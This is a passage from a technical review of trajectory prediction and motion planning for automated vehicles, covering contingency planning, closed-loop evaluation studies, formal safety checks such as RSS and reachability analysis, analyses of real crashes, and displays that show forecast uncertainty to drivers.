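Here $\pi_s$ is the probability of future $s$, $z_{k,s}$ and $u_{k,s}$ are the car's state and commands at step $k$, $J$ is the cost of that step, and $k_b$ is the last step the plans share. Each plan must also avoid a collision in its own future.

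Suppose the automated car is 60 m from the driveway at 20 m/s. Hard braking takes 25 m, so the car can hold its speed for 1.75 seconds and still stop. That is enough if the other driver's choice usually becomes clear within a second, but if it takes three seconds, the car must slow down first. Braking gently at 3 m/s² from the start gives it four seconds before it must brake hard.

Requiring a safe plan for each predicted manoeuvre also makes wrong probabilities less dangerous. Even if the predictor gives a probability of 0.998 that the other car will not stop, the planner must still have a safe plan in case it does, so it cannot commit to steering behind the car straight away. This protection is lost if the predictor does not include stopping among its modes, or if the planner discards that mode as too unlikely.

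With many road users, a plan for every combination of modes would take too long to compute. The method has five steps:

1. The predictor supplies six modes for each road user.
2. For each mode, the planner calculates a corridor, the positions that the car can reach at each moment without a collision.
3. It merges corridors that overlap enough, keeping only the positions they share and adding their probabilities.
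4. It finds the latest moment at which the car can still choose between the remaining corridors. If the uncertainty would last longer than that, it switches to a more cautious corridor where one exists.
5. It optimises a plan for each corridor, carries out the first command and starts again.

In one junction scene, the planner estimated that it needed 1.7 seconds to tell which future was happening, but its preferred corridors allowed only 0.9 seconds. It replaced the faster corridor and completed the turn. A version without the fourth step failed to cross safely.

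Bouzidi, Derajic and colleagues also simulated 100 random merges among three other vehicles:

| Planner | Merged | Gave up | Collided | Computing time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Likeliest path only | 87% | 7% | 6% | 36 ms |
| One plan for the four likeliest modes | 87% | 13% | 0% | 64 ms |
| Separate plans for the four likeliest modes | 92% | 7% | 1% | 233 ms |
| Separate plans for two merged corridors | 96% | 4% | 0% | 64 ms |

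Planning for several futures prevented the collisions, and postponing the decision avoided most of the abandoned merges. But 100 runs without a collision could also occur with a true collision rate of 3%, and the other vehicles followed a simple formula for keeping their distance, so they behaved more predictably than human drivers.

### When caution goes wrong

A planner can also brake too often when the predictor overestimates a risk. Suppose one car in 1,000 pulls out, but the predictor puts the chance at 1%. With the penalties above, continuing would incur an average penalty of 1, but the planner brakes every time and incurs a penalty of 5.

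A planner that has to stay out of large regions can stop the car altogether, which is known as the freezing robot problem. The way planners represent vehicles makes this worse. *Tight Collision Avoidance for Stochastic Optimal Control* (2025) reports that most planners treat the car as a point and enlarge the obstacles to compensate, which works poorly in dense traffic or when parking. A circle around a car 4.8 m long and 1.9 m wide has a radius of 2.6 m. Two such circles overlap when the cars pass in neighbouring lanes 3.5 m apart, even before the planner adds a margin for uncertainty.

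Liang and colleagues keep the robot moving by lowering the confidence level until a path exists. This weakens the guarantee.

Serfling and colleagues tested both kinds of error by changing the uncertainties given to their planner, which had to steer a simulated robot 36 m along a corridor 6 m wide. In the moderately crowded scene, switching from understated to overstated prediction uncertainty increased the travel time from 46 to 63 seconds, while the success rate stayed at about 99%. In the most crowded scene, the same switch increased the travel time from 47 to 57 seconds but raised the success rate from 88% to 95%.

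When they also overstated the robot's uncertainty about its own position, the robot sped up in the most crowded scene and its success rate there fell to 67%. Serfling and colleagues attribute this to probability dilution. Suppose a path leads straight through a pedestrian's predicted position, and anything closer than 0.8 m counts as a collision. If the forecast has a standard deviation of 2 m in each direction, the collision probability is 7.7%. At 4 m it is 2.0%, because the same total probability covers a larger area. A planner with a 5% limit would reject the path in the first case and accept it in the second, although the pedestrian's position is less certain. A planner that had to avoid the 95% region would instead become more restrictive as uncertainty grew. At 4 m, that region has a radius of 9.8 m and blocks the whole corridor.

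The paper's two formulas for its collision limit are inconsistent. One caps the probability at 5%, while the other rejects only plans above 95%. If the software uses the second, the limit would hardly ever have applied, and the results would reflect only the penalty in the planner's objective. The stated collision risks were also too low in every version. In the most crowded scene, the version that understated prediction and position uncertainty had an average stated risk of 0.09%, but the robot was within collision distance of someone 4.8% of the time. Even in the most cautious version, the figures were 1.6% and 4.1%.

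Needless hard braking can also cause a rear-end crash, as in the earlier motorway example. A fixed braking cost leaves out this risk. If braking has a 1 in 20 chance of causing a rear-end crash that costs 400, its cost rises from 5 to 25, and continuing becomes better for any pull-out probability below 2.5%. The planner therefore also needs a forecast for the driver behind.

### Forecast scores and driving quality

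Wang and colleagues criticise prediction benchmarks for ignoring how the planner uses the forecasts. Tran, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *What Truly Matters in Trajectory Prediction for Autonomous Driving?*, tested how much this matters. They measured the errors of eight predictors, from constant velocity to neural networks, on recordings from a traffic simulator. They then ran each predictor through 50 simulated driving scenarios with each of two planners, one that treated the forecast as certain and one that allowed for uncertainty. The driving score combined safety, speed and smoothness.

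Errors on the recordings did not predict the driving score. With the more sophisticated planner, predictors with larger errors tended to drive better, though this may have been chance. Errors measured while the predictor was guiding the car predicted the score better. Tran and colleagues call the difference between recorded traffic and traffic that responds to the car the dynamics gap, and attribute 77.0% of the mismatch to it with the simpler planner and 70.3% with the more sophisticated one. The contributions of all the factors they tested add up to more than 100%, so these percentages are not shares of a whole. Their figures also imply a correlation of only about −0.5 for the more sophisticated planner, which is weak evidence with eight predictors.

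The driveway scene shows how such a gap can arise. Suppose that in a recording the approaching car held its speed and the other driver waited. A predictor tested on that recording scores well if it forecasts waiting and badly if it forecasts pulling out. On the road, a forecast of waiting makes the automated car hold its speed, so the driver waits. A forecast of pulling out makes the car slow down, so the driver pulls out. Both forecasts come true, but the recording contains only one outcome. The research on conformal prediction found that the same feedback can upset calibration.

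A predictor's scores on recorded data also don't reflect its computing time. Tran and colleagues measured driving performance in a simulator. When it ran in real time, the more sophisticated planner scored 0.75 with constant-velocity predictions and 0.62 with predictions from HiVT, a neural network. When the planner had 30 times as long, the scores were 0.76 and 0.75.

### Closed-loop tests from 2025 and 2026

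Bouzidi, Schlauch and colleagues (2025), in *Closing the Loop*, compared a planner that uses only the likeliest path with a contingency planner. They selected 50 scenes from nuPlan in which the automated car and another road user would have reached the same point within three seconds of each other. Some of the results were:

| Predictor | Average error on recordings | Collisions, likeliest path | Collisions, contingency planner |
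|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect forecasts | 0 m | 12% | 2% |
| Wayformer | 0.50 m | 14% | 6% |
| MTR | 0.60 m | 12% | 8% |
| MTR-Mini | 0.64 m | 16% | 2% |
| Six simple motion models | 2.23 m | 18% | 4% |

MTR-Mini has 86% fewer parameters than MTR but scored higher overall with the contingency planner (0.850 against 0.818). Their collision rates differ by only three scenes, so this is weak evidence that the smaller network is safer. The planner had a clearer effect, since switching to the contingency planner reduced collisions for all eight predictors, though average speed also fell by 6% to 16%. Accuracy still mattered to some extent, as the simple motion models had the lowest overall score with that planner (0.748).

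Forecasts that kept changing from one moment to the next seemed to harm the likeliest-path planner, which then kept changing its plan. Tran and colleagues had found only a weak link between such changes and driving quality, so the effect may depend on the planner. In the pedestrian study with the chi-squared loss, Cheraghi Pouria and colleagues saw the robot's success rate rise from 80% to 91% even though one predictor's average error rose from 1.14 m to 3.25 m. The robot took twice as long, however.

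The nuPlan test was only partly closed-loop, because the other road users repeated their recorded movements whatever the car did. *Goal-Oriented Reactive Simulation for Closed-Loop Trajectory Prediction* (2026) uses the same approach for testing, on the grounds that reactive road users would mix errors in the simulator's behaviour models with the predictor's own. This makes comparisons fairer, but it removes the reactions that Tran and colleagues found so important.

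*Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compares published results for complete driving systems. These results concern the car's own planned path, so they are only indirect evidence about forecasts. The paper reports a rank correlation of −0.36 between distance error and closed-loop driving score across seven systems, although the numbers in its table give −0.14. Neither value differs reliably from zero. A different open-loop score, which checks the planned path for collisions, road departures and progress, had a correlation of 0.90 with the closed-loop score across eight systems, so open-loop tests can be useful if they measure the right things.

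Progress alone had a correlation of 0.83, and avoiding collisions only 0.45. SafeDrive, the system with the best collision score, fell from third place in the open-loop ranking to fifth in the closed-loop one. The researchers attribute this to penalties for driving too slowly, but they describe the scoring rules they used as counting slow driving separately. A high closed-loop score doesn't prove safety either. Under the benchmark's stricter rules, a collision with a vehicle multiplies the score by 0.6 and each penalty for slow driving multiplies it by 0.7, so two slow-driving penalties lower the score more than a collision does. *WorkIng* (2026), a dataset of motorway work zones, points out that tests on recordings cannot show this trade-off, because the recording fixes how far the car gets.

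The best evidence that forecast scores matter comes from Waymo's *Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning* (2025). Researchers trained forecasting networks of many sizes on up to 447,000 hours of human driving, then briefly retrained them to plan the automated car's path. They tested the planners in 30-second simulations in which some road users reacted and others followed recordings. As training compute grew, forecast errors and the number of failed simulations both fell. A simulation failed if the car collided or made much more or less progress than the human driver, so the failure count is not a crash rate.

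The researchers suggest that earlier studies found no such link because they compared networks that differed in design, size and training objective at once. This plausibly explains most of the conflict. If so, a developer might use open-loop scores to track successive versions of one network, but not to choose between different designs. MTR and MTR-Mini do share a design, but 50 scenes are too few to refute the Waymo result.

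A network can drive well in closed-loop tests and still predict other vehicles' movements too late. Jeon, Kim and colleagues (2026) studied networks that drive without a separate predictor in *What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving*. They trained simple classifiers to infer, from a network's internal vectors, where nearby vehicles would be one to four seconds later. Training the networks on more scenes improved their driving scores, but in near-collisions the information about the critical vehicle often appeared too late. When Jeon and colleagues edited the vectors to correct a wrong prediction, the plan they decoded from the network moved to a safer path. This suggests that better predictions would improve the driving, though a safer decoded plan is weaker evidence than a collision avoided in simulation.

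## Safety limits that do not depend on the forecast

A developer can also design the car so that a wrong forecast is less likely to end in a collision. The planner uses the learned forecast to choose a smooth and efficient path, but a separate check decides whether the car may follow it. The check assumes fixed limits on what other road users do, for example that no car brakes harder than 8 m/s², and rejects any path that could lead to a collision within those limits. It uses no probabilities, so it allows for hard braking ahead even if the predictor wrongly gives that a probability of 0.01%.

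This design does not require learning one-in-100-million probabilities from driving data, which Cheng and colleagues found infeasible, but someone still has to choose the limits.

### A formula for the following distance

The best-known rules for such a check are Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), which Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua developed at Mobileye and described in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017). No car can avoid every collision, since a car surrounded by others on a motorway can do nothing if one of them swerves into it. RSS therefore aims for a car that never causes a collision and can make up for other drivers' reasonable mistakes. The car must keep enough distance from the car ahead, not cut in recklessly, not insist on its right of way, take care where its view is limited, and avoid a crash whenever it can do so without causing another.

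For a car following another in the same lane, the minimum safe distance is

$$d_{\min} = \left[ v_r\,\rho + \tfrac{1}{2}a_{\text{accel}}\,\rho^2 + \frac{(v_r + \rho\, a_{\text{accel}})^2}{2\,b_{\min}} - \frac{v_f^2}{2\,b_{\max}} \right]_+$$

Here $v_r$ and $v_f$ are the speeds of the rear and front cars, $\rho$ is the rear car's response time, and $a_{\text{accel}}$ is its maximum acceleration during that time. The rear car then brakes at $b_{\min}$ or harder, while the front car brakes at no more than $b_{\max}$. The plus sign means that a negative result counts as zero.

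Suppose both cars are travelling at 20 m/s and the response time is 0.5 s. The rear car accelerates at up to 2 m/s² during that time, then brakes at 4 m/s² or harder, while the front car brakes at up to 8 m/s². In the worst case, the rear car covers 10.25 m before it brakes and 55.1 m while braking. The front car covers 25 m, so the safe distance is about 40 m. Most of this distance comes from assuming that the rear car brakes only half as hard as the front one. If the rear car were also guaranteed to brake at 8 m/s² or harder, 13 m would be enough.

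When the gap becomes too small, the rear car must respond as the formula assumes until the gap is safe again or the car has stopped. The proof that the rear car never hits the front car is by induction. The gap is safe at the start, the required response prevents a collision whenever the gap becomes unsafe, and the car then continues from a safe gap or a standstill. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) confirms the result with KeYmaera X, a program that checks proofs about systems combining software decisions with physical motion. In traffic, the car calculates a separate acceleration limit for each nearby vehicle and obeys the strictest.

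### Computing everywhere another road user could be

Set-based prediction applies the same idea to any direction of movement. The software starts from a road user's measured position and speed, allows for measurement error, and computes every position the road user could reach within the assumed limits. Unlike a conformal region, which can miss the true position with some probability, this set contains it whenever the measurements and assumptions hold. But the set grows quickly. If a car can speed up or slow down at up to 5 m/s², its possible positions span 5 m after one second and 20 m after two.

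A planner that had to avoid such regions for eight seconds would rarely find a path. Pek and Althoff, in *Fail-safe Motion Planning for Online Verification of Autonomous Vehicles Using Convex Optimization*, therefore check only the first part of the intended path, followed by an escape:

1. The planner proposes a path based on what the others will most likely do.
2. The check computes the regions that the others could lawfully reach.
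3. It finds the last moment on the path at which the car can still escape by braking or swerving, and plans that escape. The escape has to end in a state that the car can keep up safely for as long as necessary, such as standing still in a suitable place.
4. If the first part and the escape avoid every region, the car may set off along the path. Otherwise it continues with the last path that passed, including its escape.

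The car starts at a standstill and always has an escape manoeuvre from the previous cycle, so it still has a safe plan if one check fails. *Online Verification of Automated Road Vehicles Using Reachability Analysis* (Althoff and Dolan, 2014) had already demonstrated this kind of verification in test drives.

The check does not depend on how the planner works. In *An Online Verification Framework for Motion Planning of Self-driving Vehicles*, Pek, Koschi and Althoff place it between the planner and the controller, so a developer can change the planner without recertifying it. They also store the latest escape manoeuvre in a separate memory, so the car can still carry it out if the computer running the check fails. *SanDRA* (2025) applies a similar check to manoeuvres chosen by a language model.

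A car's designed fallback may not be available on a particular road. *Re-imagining ISO 26262 in the Age of Autonomous Vehicles* (Shinde, Hajieghrary and colleagues, 2026) proposes grading the fallback twice on a four-step scale, once for the design and once for what tests support in a given scene. A blocked hard shoulder or sun glare can make the second grade worse. The developer then has to test more, change the design or exclude such roads from the operational design domain.

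### Tests on a track and in recorded traffic

Pek and Althoff tested a BMW in 127 runs at up to 15 m/s. The obstacles were foam dummies or existed only in simulation. In one run, they replaced the planner with one that set random speeds and made the car weave from side to side. The car accelerated to about 10 m/s towards a foam car before the check took over and stopped it just short. In other runs, the car swerved around a simulated vehicle that cut in and braked, and around a pedestrian who walked into its lane.

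The car stayed safe in every run, but by the rule of three this is compatible with a failure rate of up to 2.4%. The check also used mild limits, assuming that other vehicles brake at no more than 5 m/s² and that pedestrians move at no more than 2 m/s. By the paper's formula, a car following at 13.9 m/s needs a gap of about 9 m under that braking limit, but 16 m if the vehicle ahead can brake at 8 m/s², as it can on dry tarmac.

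To find out how often the check would interfere with normal driving, they recorded four afternoon drives by a human along a 17 km route into Munich and applied the check afterwards. In the drive with the most interventions, 6,056 of 6,157 checks passed. Pek and Althoff examined the other 101 by hand:

| Reason the check failed | Number | Intervention justified? |
|---|---|---|
| The human driver was too close to the vehicle ahead | 26 | Yes |
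| The sensor data left too much uncertainty | 18 | Yes |
| A pedestrian suddenly entered the lane | 3 | Yes |
| The check did not know the right-of-way rules | 33 | No |
| The software failed to find an existing escape | 14 | No |
| A vehicle drove off the edge of the map | 7 | No |

The failed checks amount to about 23 seconds of a 23-minute drive. The longest unjustified intervention would have lasted 1.75 seconds and slowed the car by 30%. Prediction and escape planning together took 36 ms on average, during which a car at 20 m/s travels 0.7 m.

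These results are good, but they measure interference rather than prevented crashes. The largest group of unjustified interventions occurred because the check had no right-of-way rules and assumed that oncoming vehicles would turn across the car's path when they were required to wait. Adding those rules would remove these interventions, but it would also remove the protection against a driver who turns without waiting.

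In *Using online verification to prevent autonomous vehicles from causing accidents*, Pek, Manzinger and colleagues (2020) tested the check on critical scenes recorded in city traffic. Even when its planner ignored all other road users, the car followed only safe paths, meaning paths on which it causes no accident as long as everyone else obeys the traffic rules.

### The limits that IEEE 2846 leaves open

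IEEE, an engineering association that publishes technical standards, issued standard 2846 in April 2022. It lists the assumptions about other road users that developers must consider when they build models of safe driving. In its overview, IEEE (2022) defines "reasonably foreseeable" behaviour as "technically possible and with a credible or measurable rate of occurrence". For each of several common situations, the standard names the quantities that need a limit. When the automated car is following a vehicle, for example, the limit concerns that vehicle's braking:

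$$\beta^{\text{lon}}(t) \le \beta^{\text{lon}}_{\max}.$$

For a pedestrian crossing the road, the limits cover speed, response time and how quickly the pedestrian can change direction. *Extraction of Road Users' Behavior From Realistic Data* (2023) describes similar limits on speed and acceleration, along and across the road. The standard also includes the possibility that other road users violate the right of way.

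But it gives no value for $\beta^{\text{lon}}_{\max}$ or any other limit, probably partly because no single value would suit every road, country and type of road user. The working group's review of published measurements includes maximum pedestrian speeds of 1.8 m/s for walking, 4.0 m/s for jogging and 12.4 m/s for running, a speed only an elite sprinter could reach. Regulators had also set few values. Germany allowed developers to assume that vehicles ahead brake at no more than 10 m/s², which would increase the distance in the RSS example from 40 m to 45 m.

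Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues want regulators to choose the values, because a higher limit on the front car's braking makes the model more reliable but the driving more defensive. *Analysis of draft EU ADS Performance Requirements* (2021) gives the example of a racing car that brakes at 4g, which would raise the following distance to 60 m. With no limit, the automated car would have to assume that any moving vehicle could stop instantly, and the distance would be 65 m. A lane of 5 m long cars travelling at 20 m/s could then carry about 1,020 cars an hour instead of 1,590.

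IEEE (2024) has since published recommended practice 3321 on how to choose and validate the values. The choice still depends on how rare an event has to be before a developer may ignore it. *A Quantitative Method to Determine What Collisions Are Reasonably Foreseeable and Preventable* (2023) estimates from driving data that, with a threshold of once in ten hours, braking by the vehicle ahead is reasonably foreseeable only up to 2.34 m/s². With that limit and the other values from the RSS example, a gap of 2 m would count as safe at 20 m/s. A fleet that drives 10,000 hours a day would meet braking above the limit about 1,000 times a day.

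The check still requires a judgement about rare behaviour, but a simpler one, because a single braking limit applies in every scene, anyone can inspect it, and tyre grip sets its maximum. A predictor would need an accurate probability of hard braking for each scene.

### Broken rules and blocked roads

Physical limits work well for a vehicle ahead but much less well for one waiting at the side. Suppose the car in the driveway is 2 m from the automated car's path and can accelerate at 3 m/s², so it could be in the way after 1.15 s. The automated car is travelling at 20 m/s, responds in 0.5 s and brakes at 8 m/s². If it is at least 35 m away, it can stop. If it is within 16 m, it can get past in time, allowing 7 m for its own length and the other car's width. Between those distances it can do neither. At 10 m/s this stretch runs from 11 m to 4.5 m, and some such stretch exists at every speed.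 A check that relied only on physical limits would never allow the automated car to pass while the other driver waited there.

If the check instead assumes that the driver will give way, the automated car may pass at 20 m/s but has no protection against a late pull-out. RSS still requires the car to brake for someone who takes its right of way, if braking can prevent the collision. If it is too late, RSS assigns the blame to the other driver, but the crash is just as severe. The forecast therefore still has to determine how fast the car approaches a driveway.

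Pek and Althoff criticise RSS for assuming that others follow common-sense rules, but their own guarantee covers only lawful behaviour. The earlier framework partly addresses this by dropping an assumption for any road user who violates it. For instance, the software assumes that a vehicle will stay out of oncoming lanes until it detects that vehicle entering one. This helps when a driver has been on the wrong side of the road for several seconds, but less when someone suddenly swerves across, because the stored escape manoeuvre relies on the assumption that has just failed.

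Hidden road users pose the same choice between blocked traffic and incomplete protection. *Tackling Occlusions & Limited Sensor Range with Set-based Safety Verification* (2018) extends the method to road users that the sensors cannot yet detect. Mobileye's *Implementing the RSS Model on NHTSA Pre-Crash Scenarios* considers a child running out at 10 km/h from behind a parked car. The automated car might detect the child only 0.3 m ahead, so a strict rule would keep the car below 1 m/s even if it drove 5 m to the side of the parked cars. Mobileye assumes the child needs about 15 m to stop, but its own parameters give only about 5 m, so a car slightly further from the parked cars could drive faster, though most residential streets are too narrow for that.

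Mobileye considers such slow driving too defensive and replaces the strict rule with a test of responsibility. The car must have approached at a reasonable speed. Once the child becomes visible, the car must brake and must not accelerate, and its average speed from that moment until the impact must be lower than the child's. A car that meets these conditions is not responsible under this test, but it can still hit the child.

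The check can also cause a collision by making the car brake. When Pek and Althoff plan an escape within the car's own lane, they ignore the vehicle behind because the law requires its driver to keep a safe distance, though many drivers do not. In the earlier motorway example, with a driver following 30 m behind at 30 m/s, an emergency stop would satisfy the check but still lead to a rear-end crash.

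### Shared sensors and object tracks

A check that uses no learned forecast is unaffected by gaps in the predictor's training data. For example, if that data includes no vehicles being towed backwards, the check still applies its braking and acceleration limits.

The predictor and the check are much less independent in their inputs. In Pek, Koschi and Althoff's framework, the check uses the obstacles that the car's perception system has detected. Pek and Althoff assume that the sensors detect every obstacle as soon as it comes into view. If the perception system misses a pedestrian, the predictor makes no forecast for them, the planner drives towards them, and the check approves the path. A wrong speed or object class can also cause errors in both components, since the limits for a pedestrian differ from those for a car. IEEE's working-group page places perception and prediction errors outside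 the scope of standard 2846.

Even a small overlap between the planner's failures and the check's failures matters. Suppose the planner proposes a dangerous path once in 10,000 hours and the check independently misses one in 10,000 of those paths. A dangerous path then gets through once in 100 million hours. But if 1% of the dangerous paths result from an object that the perception system has missed, the check will approve all of those, and one will get through every million hours.

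One remedy is to give the check its own sensors. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues require that at least two independent subsystems can detect every object. They calculate that about 100,000 hours of recordings would then be enough to validate perception against a target of one death in a billion hours, because each subsystem alone can be far less reliable than the two together. The more often the subsystems make mistakes at the same moments, the less the calculation holds. Radar and cameras respond differently to darkness and fog, but a parked lorry can hide a child from both. A developer would have to measure how often the two fail together, which again requires data on rare events.

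The check could also ignore classification and tracking history, and treat every solid object as able to move in any direction. It would then depend less on the predictor's inputs, but the vehicle would slow down for far more harmless objects.

### Which recorded collisions a check would have prevented

The filings contain too little data to simulate a check, but enough for a rough judgement. Zoox's crash in Las Vegas is the clearest case. The software expected a car to continue out of a driveway, but the car stopped. Stopping was lawful and physically possible, so either kind of check would have rejected a path that was safe only if the car kept moving. According to the filing, the prediction was at fault, not the sensors, so the check would probably have had the car's correct position.

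A check would probably also have prevented both of Waymo's collisions with the towed pickup, if it allowed for a vehicle moving against its heading. The framework of Pek, Koschi and Althoff initially assumes that vehicles do not drive backwards, but it would have dropped this assumption once the pickup's track showed it moving backwards. The pickup was already sticking out into the lane and the relative speeds were low, so there should have been time to react.

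RSS would probably have prevented Cruise's collision with the bus if it had used the measured position and speed of the bus's rear section. It would have kept the car far enough behind that section to stop even if the bus braked hard. But Cruise's software had inferred the rear section's movement from a front section that it could no longer detect, and a check that used this inferred movement might have braked just as late.

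Whether a safety check would have allowed the left turn that led to Cruise's June 2022 crash depends on the limits it used. A check based on physical limits would have covered an oncoming driver speeding straight on from a turn lane, and would probably have stopped the Cruise car from starting its turn, whereas a check that assumed drivers obey lane markings and speed limits could have allowed it. Stopping halfway through the turn, as the car did, would not have counted as a safe escape under physical limits, because it left the car in the path of oncoming traffic.

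The Tempe death shows how much a safety check's assumptions about unknown objects matter. Uber's software detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact but kept changing her classification. A check that assumed any object in the roadway could move at walking speed in any direction would probably have made the car brake in time, provided that Uber's one-second delay did not apply to it. A check that treated unclassified objects as stationary, or assumed that people cross only at crosswalks, would have had the same weakness as the predictor.

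A check would have been least likely to help in San Francisco in October 2023. While the pedestrian was in its lane, the Cruise car accelerated from 5.5 to 13.5 mph in 2.6 seconds. At 13.5 mph it needed only about 5 m to stop, including a 0.5 s response time, so the check could have allowed the acceleration if she was further away than that. Another car then threw her into the Cruise car's path, a movement far outside any limit for someone on foot. If the Cruise car had stayed at 5.5 mph, it would have been almost 5 m further back, but the planner, rather than the check, would have had to keep the speed down.

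## Showing the car's predictions and doubts to people

A developer can also show the forecast to a person, in the hope that they will catch an error that the planner and the safety check have missed. A head-up display, which projects images onto the windscreen, can draw the path that the software expects another car to take. A colour or symbol can show how doubtful that forecast is. How much this helps depends on what the viewer can do:

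| Viewer | What they can do about a wrong forecast | What a display could usefully show |
|---|---|---|
| Driver who must take over | Brake or steer, if a few seconds remain | Where to look and when to be ready |
| Test driver | The same, and report the error to the developer | The same, plus details for reviewing the drive later |
| Remote assistant | Advise a car that is stationary or moving slowly | The futures between which the software cannot decide |
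| Passenger without controls | At most, ask the car to stop | What the car is about to do |
| Pedestrian, cyclist or other driver | Wait, go first or move away | Whether the car will give way |

### Matching trust to reliability

Designers usually want people to trust the car as much as its reliability justifies. Researchers call it misuse when a driver trusts the car too much and stops watching the road, and disuse when a driver trusts it too little and overrides it when it is right, or never switches it on.

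Researchers measure the effects of a display in several ways. *Multidimensional Assessment of Takeover Performance in Conditionally Automated Driving* (2025) used nine simulator scenarios and combined reaction times, eye movements, measured takeover quality and drivers' ratings of their own takeovers. *An Eye Gaze Heatmap Analysis of Uncertainty Head-Up Display Designs* (2024) compared where people looked with three different displays. Many studies rely on questionnaires that ask people how much they agree with statements such as "I trust the system".

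A higher trust rating is not necessarily better. If people rate their trust at 4 out of 5 both for a car that fails once in ten trips and for one that fails once in 10,000, their trust does not match the reliability of at least one of the cars. To test whether trust matches reliability, researchers have to vary the car's reliability and check whether trust changes with it.

### Drivers who must take over

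Beller, Heesen and Vollrath (2013), in *Improving the Driver–Automation Interaction*, varied the automation's reliability. Drivers used a highly automated car in a simulator while doing other tasks. Some of them saw a symbol, a confused face with open palms, when the automation was uncertain. When the automation failed, these drivers took over with more time left before a collision than drivers without the symbol. They also knew more about the automation's fallibility, yet gave it higher trust ratings.

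Colley, Speidel and colleagues (2023), in *Effects of Uncertain Trajectory Prediction Visualization in Highly Automated Vehicles*, compare this with another 2013 study, by Helldin and colleagues, which used bars to show how certain the automation was. Drivers again took over sooner, but they trusted the automation less. Takeovers improved in both studies while trust moved in opposite directions, so trust ratings are a poor substitute for measuring safety.

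Both displays depend on the software detecting its own uncertainty. Wang, He and colleagues (2026), in *From Awareness to Intent*, studied silent failures, in which the car heads for a hazard without any alarm. Each of 48 drivers faced six such failures in a moving simulator, including a parked car pulling out and a pedestrian emerging from behind an advertising board. A quarter of the drivers had no display. The others saw boxes around the objects the software had detected, the car's planned path for the next three to five seconds, or both. During a failure, the box around the hazard was missing, the planned path ran through the hazard, or both.

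Drivers rated their awareness of the situation highest when the display showed only boxes. Adding the planned path lowered these ratings, perhaps because it cluttered the view, but produced the highest trust in the car, even though the car was about to hit something. Trust in this group was about 21 points higher than in the group with no display (the average rating was 46).

Drivers took over in 186 of the 218 events analysed, and the type of display made no significant difference. Wang and colleagues argue that displays helped indirectly by improving awareness, which was associated with more successful takeovers. But for the planned path, the estimated benefit through awareness (0.33 on the model's scale) and the estimated remaining effect (−0.34) almost cancel out, although the second estimate is very uncertain. Drivers also rated their awareness after each event, when they already knew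 whether they had reacted, so a successful takeover may have raised the rating, rather than better awareness leading to the takeover.

Drivers took over on average only 1.1 seconds before the collision, although the hazard, or a clue to it, was visible for about ten seconds. The simulator counted any firm steering movement or press of the brake pedal as a success and skipped the rest of the scene. At 20 m/s, a driver who brakes at 8 m/s² with 1.1 seconds left still hits the obstacle at about 7 m/s.

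Real drivers may do worse, because these participants had practised on one failure and then met six more in a single session. Someone whose car fails once a year has far less reason to keep watching. The Tempe operator was looking at a phone even though their job was to supervise a test car. A windscreen display would have helped them little unless it also made a sound or shook the seat.

### Why a warning comes too late in the driveway

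Suppose a driver needs 1.5 seconds to notice a warning and brake. At 20 m/s the car covers 30 m in that time and another 25 m while braking hard, so the warning has to come at least 55 m, or 2.75 seconds, before the driveway. If the forecast looks sound until one second before the collision, the car reaches the other vehicle before the driver starts to brake. A display that gives several seconds of warning in fog or roadworks doesn't help with this kind of error.

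The software may predict earlier than a person that another driver could pull out. But if its uncertainty rises early enough for a person to respond, the planner can respond sooner by slowing down. A person adds most when they know something missing from the software's data, for example that the pickup ahead is being towed. In that case the software may never signal uncertainty, because it can assign high confidence to a wrong forecast. Displaying the predicted path might reveal the mistake, if the person in the automated car happens to look at it and has time to act. Boxes around detected objects would not, since the software can detect a vehicle correctly and still mispredict where it will go.

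### One path, several paths or a single signal

Drawing only the most likely path keeps the view simple, but in the driveway scene it would hide a 30% chance that the car pulls out.

Colley, Speidel and colleagues tested this format in two online studies. In the first, 280 people each watched a two-minute video of a simulated ride that showed either no paths or one of 12 designs. The designs combined a line, a double line or a widening cone with colour and fading to indicate uncertainty. None of them significantly changed trust, perceived safety or mental workload compared with showing no paths, but with only about 21 people per design, the study could have missed small effects. The colours also ran from blue near each vehicle to red at the far end of its path in every situation, so they could not show which vehicle was hard to predict.

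The second study used a trained predictor and a recording of a real drive. The predictor produced six possible paths for each vehicle, but the video showed only the most likely one. The 238 participants saw the car's own planned path, the other vehicles' predicted paths, both or neither. Showing the car's own path raised trust from 3.4 to 3.7 out of 5. According to the abstract, the predicted paths improved perceived safety, but the results section shows no significant difference.

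Showing the predicted paths raised people's ratings of the car's steering, from 5.5 to 5.9 out of 7, and of its speed control. The drive was identical in every version, with a human at the wheel throughout, so the display alone made the automation seem more capable. This effect could lead people to trust the automation too much.

**Several weighted paths** show more of what the predictor knows. At the University of Alcalá and partner institutions, Carrasco Limeros, Majchrowska and colleagues (2023), in *Towards trustworthy multi-modal motion prediction*, surveyed 39 technical experts about images of forecasts:

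| Comparison | Preference | Difference in average rating (out of 5) |
|---|---|---|
| Several paths or one, first predictor | 80% preferred several | 0.8 in favour of several |
| Several paths or one, second predictor | 67% preferred several | Almost none |
| Three paths or ten | 59% preferred three | Not significant |
| Six seconds ahead or two | 85% preferred six | 1.5 in favour of six |
| Paths grouped by intention, with probabilities, or separate paths | 87% preferred groups | 0.9 in favour of groups |

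The second predictor drew 12 paths without probabilities, which participants found hard to interpret. Grouping the paths by intention, such as staying in lane or turning, solved this for most participants. The participants were experts judging still images without time pressure, so their opinions are more relevant to an engineer reviewing a test drive, or perhaps a remote assistant with a stationary car, than to a driver with two seconds to act.

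The grouping also discards paths that leave the road or run against oncoming traffic. Wrong-way paths alone made up almost 7% of the second predictor's output. Discarding both kinds makes the picture tidier, but it hides some of the predictor's errors from the engineer, as well as any correct forecast that someone will drive on the wrong side.

The grouping can distort the probabilities too. The method adds up the scores of the paths in each group to get $p_k$, then displays

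$$\gamma_k = \frac{e^{p_k}}{\sum_j e^{p_j}}.$$

If the scores are already probabilities, this step pushes them closer together. A forecast of 90% and 10% becomes 69% and 31%, and with two groups no intention could exceed 73%. A display built this way would greatly understate a well-calibrated predictor's confidence.

**A shaded region** shows the spread of possible positions, but it can be too large to be useful. The conformal regions, for example, were larger than many junctions. In the first video study, people who saw the cone rated their understanding of the situation lower than those who saw a plain line (12.9 against 14.4), but the difference may be due to chance (p = 0.08).

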